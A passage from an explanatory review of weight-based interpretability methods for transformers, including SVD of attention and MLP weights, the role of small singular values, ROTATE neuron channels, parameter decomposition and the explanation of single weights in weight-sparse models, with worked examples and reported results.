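On IOI, accuracy fell from 79% to 70%, and on choosing "he" or "she" it fell from 77% to 75%. Greater-Than has many right answers, so a different year is not necessarily wrong, but 33% is still weak evidence that the circuit does what the model does. The remaining circuits are also large in absolute terms, since GPT-2 small has about 37,000 of these directions and 9% would be more than 3,000.

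The high masks were mostly in heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified, which is some evidence that the method works. Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, one of the heads that copy the right name. Names scored positively on the seventh direction of its QK matrix (3.5 on average), while words for actions scored negatively (−4.4). The 28th direction responded to names, often more strongly the first time they appeared. SVD can therefore divide a head's attention into parts that a single label such as "name mover" does not distinguish.

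The learned selection also had a much lower KL divergence than random singular directions or those with the largest singular values. The size of a singular value is therefore a poor basis for choosing directions for a task. But both baselines also use singular vectors, so these comparisons can't show that singular vectors are the right directions to mask. Learning masks for a randomly rotated set of directions would test that.

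Ahmad and colleagues also reversed the model's choice between "he" and "she" by setting the activations of a few directions to their averages for the other gender. To get near-complete reversal, they had to multiply the singular values as well, in one test by 20. This confirms that the directions can control the pronoun, but such large values may not occur in normal use.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) applies the same idea to MLP layers without training masks. It calls each term a detector-effector unit, because one singular vector detects a pattern and the other writes the response. For an output matrix, the direct contribution of a unit to a token's logit is

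σ · (v · a) · (u · u_t)

where a is the vector of neuron activations and u_t is the token's unembedding vector, leaving aside the final normalisation. If σ is 3, the pattern reads 2 and the written direction has a dot product of 0.5 with "Rome", the unit adds 3 to that logit. Xue and Andrzejak report that on the GPT-2 family this finds the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second model. The speed makes it attractive for a first look. It does not remove the problem of right angles, and a direct contribution leaves out effects through later layers.

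### Small singular values

The habit of reading only the top 30 or 50 directions assumes that the rest matter less. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested this assumption with random matrix theory, which predicts the singular values of a matrix filled with independent random numbers. For a large matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, they lie between

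s√n · (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n · (1 + √(m/n))

where s is the standard deviation of the entries. An MLP matrix in BERT measures 768 by 3,072, so √(m/n) is 0.5 and the values should lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times s√n. Training starts from random weights, so a value outside this range suggests that the model has learned something along that direction. In a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so no value can fall below it.

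Staats and colleagues found singular values above the range in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, and also below it in several MLP matrices. The directions whose values fell outside the range were also more similar than the others to the main directions along which the layer's inputs vary. This suggests that the models use both the largest and the smallest singular values.

They then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all matrices of one type in Pythia. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. A small singular value can be useful because it suppresses a direction relative to the others. The word list for that direction would then describe what the layer filters out.

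In BERT, removing the smallest singular values before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions hardly affected the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. This result comes from one model and one task, but it is a reason to include the smallest values when studying what fine-tuning changed.

The attention-output matrices stayed close to the random prediction, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the readable OV directions. Staats and colleagues decomposed the output weights of all heads together, while Millidge and Black decomposed the product of one head's output and value weights. Structure in a single head could disappear in the combined matrix.

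### Rotating a neuron towards fewer words

SVD requires a matrix and ignores that an MLP computes neuron by neuron. The ROTATE method, introduced in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), instead starts from one neuron's weight vector and looks for nearby directions that affect only a few words.

It measures this selectivity by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the scores' distance from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 of 1,000 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98. To check that kurtosis is a reasonable guide, Avrahamy and colleagues tested it on neurons that earlier researchers had identified as representing one concept. The typical neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo 7B.

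For a weight vector w, the method works as follows:

1. Start from a random reflection of w and adjust it to get a vector v that minimises −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w). The cosine term keeps v close to the neuron.
2. Save v as one of the neuron's "vocabulary channels".
3. Hide the tokens that v affects most, so that the next search finds something else, and repeat up to 50 times.

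The channels don't have to be at right angles to each other, and finding them requires no text. Avrahamy and colleagues compared them with the SAE features most similar to the neuron's weights in two tests, using 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In the first test, a channel passed if texts written to fit its description activated the neuron significantly more than neutral texts did. In the second, a judge had to pick which of five descriptions explained a text that activated the neuron.

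| Method | Written texts activate the neuron | Judge picks the right description |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 46–71% | 49–60% |
| Best SAE version | 34–49% | 41–49% |
| Random | 17–25% | 20% |

Removing a channel from the neuron's input weights mostly silenced the neuron on texts that matched the channel and left it active on others. The test's design partly produces this result, because it assigns each text to the channel that the residual stream matches best. On the output side, removing a channel reduced that channel's words in text decoded from the neuron's weights by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel increased those words slightly on average, with large variation.

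Combining the channels also produced better descriptions of whole neurons. A judge preferred them to the descriptions by Choi and colleagues in 63% to 69% of comparisons on moderately activating text, where descriptions based on top examples are weakest. On the strongest activations in the Pile, ROTATE was nearly tied with a method that uses both top examples and projected words. ROTATE finds a neuron's separate roles without a corpus, but it still needs one to describe them, because the explainer sees each channel's top activating examples as well as its words. It also shares the main weakness of word lists, since a role with no characteristic vocabulary would be hard to find.

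### Learning components of the weights

Like SVD, parameter decomposition writes a model's weights as a sum of simple parts, but it generally aims to learn parts such that the model needs as few as possible on any one input. Unlike SVD's components, these parts need not be orthogonal, and there can be more of them than the matrix's rank.

For example, suppose most texts given to the dog-and-cat matrix mention only one of the animals. Each of those texts needs both of SVD's terms, because the right output is a combination of "pets" and "dogs versus cats". Splitting the same matrix into one part for dogs and one for cats means each of those texts needs only one part. This split would score better under parameter decomposition, but SVD can't return it because the two outputs are 60 degrees apart instead of perpendicular.

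Published versions include APD, SPD and L3D, all from 2025, and VPD, from the interpretability company Goodfire. Linsefors cites VPD's small number of active components as evidence against superposition in MLP neurons. This evidence depends on the model actually using those components. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, point out that a learned decomposition may instead reflect its own training objective. A learned decomposition also needs training data and computation, so it loses two of SVD's practical advantages.

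### Explaining single weights

A different solution is to train the model so that its weights need no decomposition. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most weights to be exactly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied one trained on Python code, with about 99% of its weights at zero, and one trained on simple stories, with about 98%. For comparison, they used a dense model trained on the same stories and Pythia-70M. They explained a random sample of the nonzero weights in the MLP layers:

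1. Set one weight to zero and measure the change in the next-token probabilities at every position in a corpus.
2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask a language model for 100 short Python functions that say where the weight matters, for example wherever the token is "import" or "from".
4. Score each function on whether it covers the weight's effect, and test the best one on new text.

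The score is based on the model's average loss. Suppose the loss is 2.0000 normally and 2.0010 without the weight. Restoring the weight only at positions where the function returns yes lowers the loss to 2.0001, which recovers 0.9 of the effect. Restoring it only where the function returns no lowers the loss to 2.0008, which recovers 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so it is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75 and the function returns yes at no more than half of the positions.

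| Model | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 version of this study, reports rates of 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones, which match those from the single sample. The rates over ten samples are better evidence because most individual weights have tiny effects, so noise can easily push one over the threshold once, especially in a dense model. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but not the order of the four models.

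The explanations can be more detailed than a description of the whole neuron. One neuron in the Python model fires on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, a distinction that the label "detects digits" would omit.

Most of the functions only check whether the current token is on a short list, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can't easily express a condition such as being inside an unfinished quotation, so some of the weights they fail to explain may still have a clear role. The larger obstacle is that the model has to be trained to be sparse. For an existing dense model, this method reliably explained at most 1.5% of the sampled weights.
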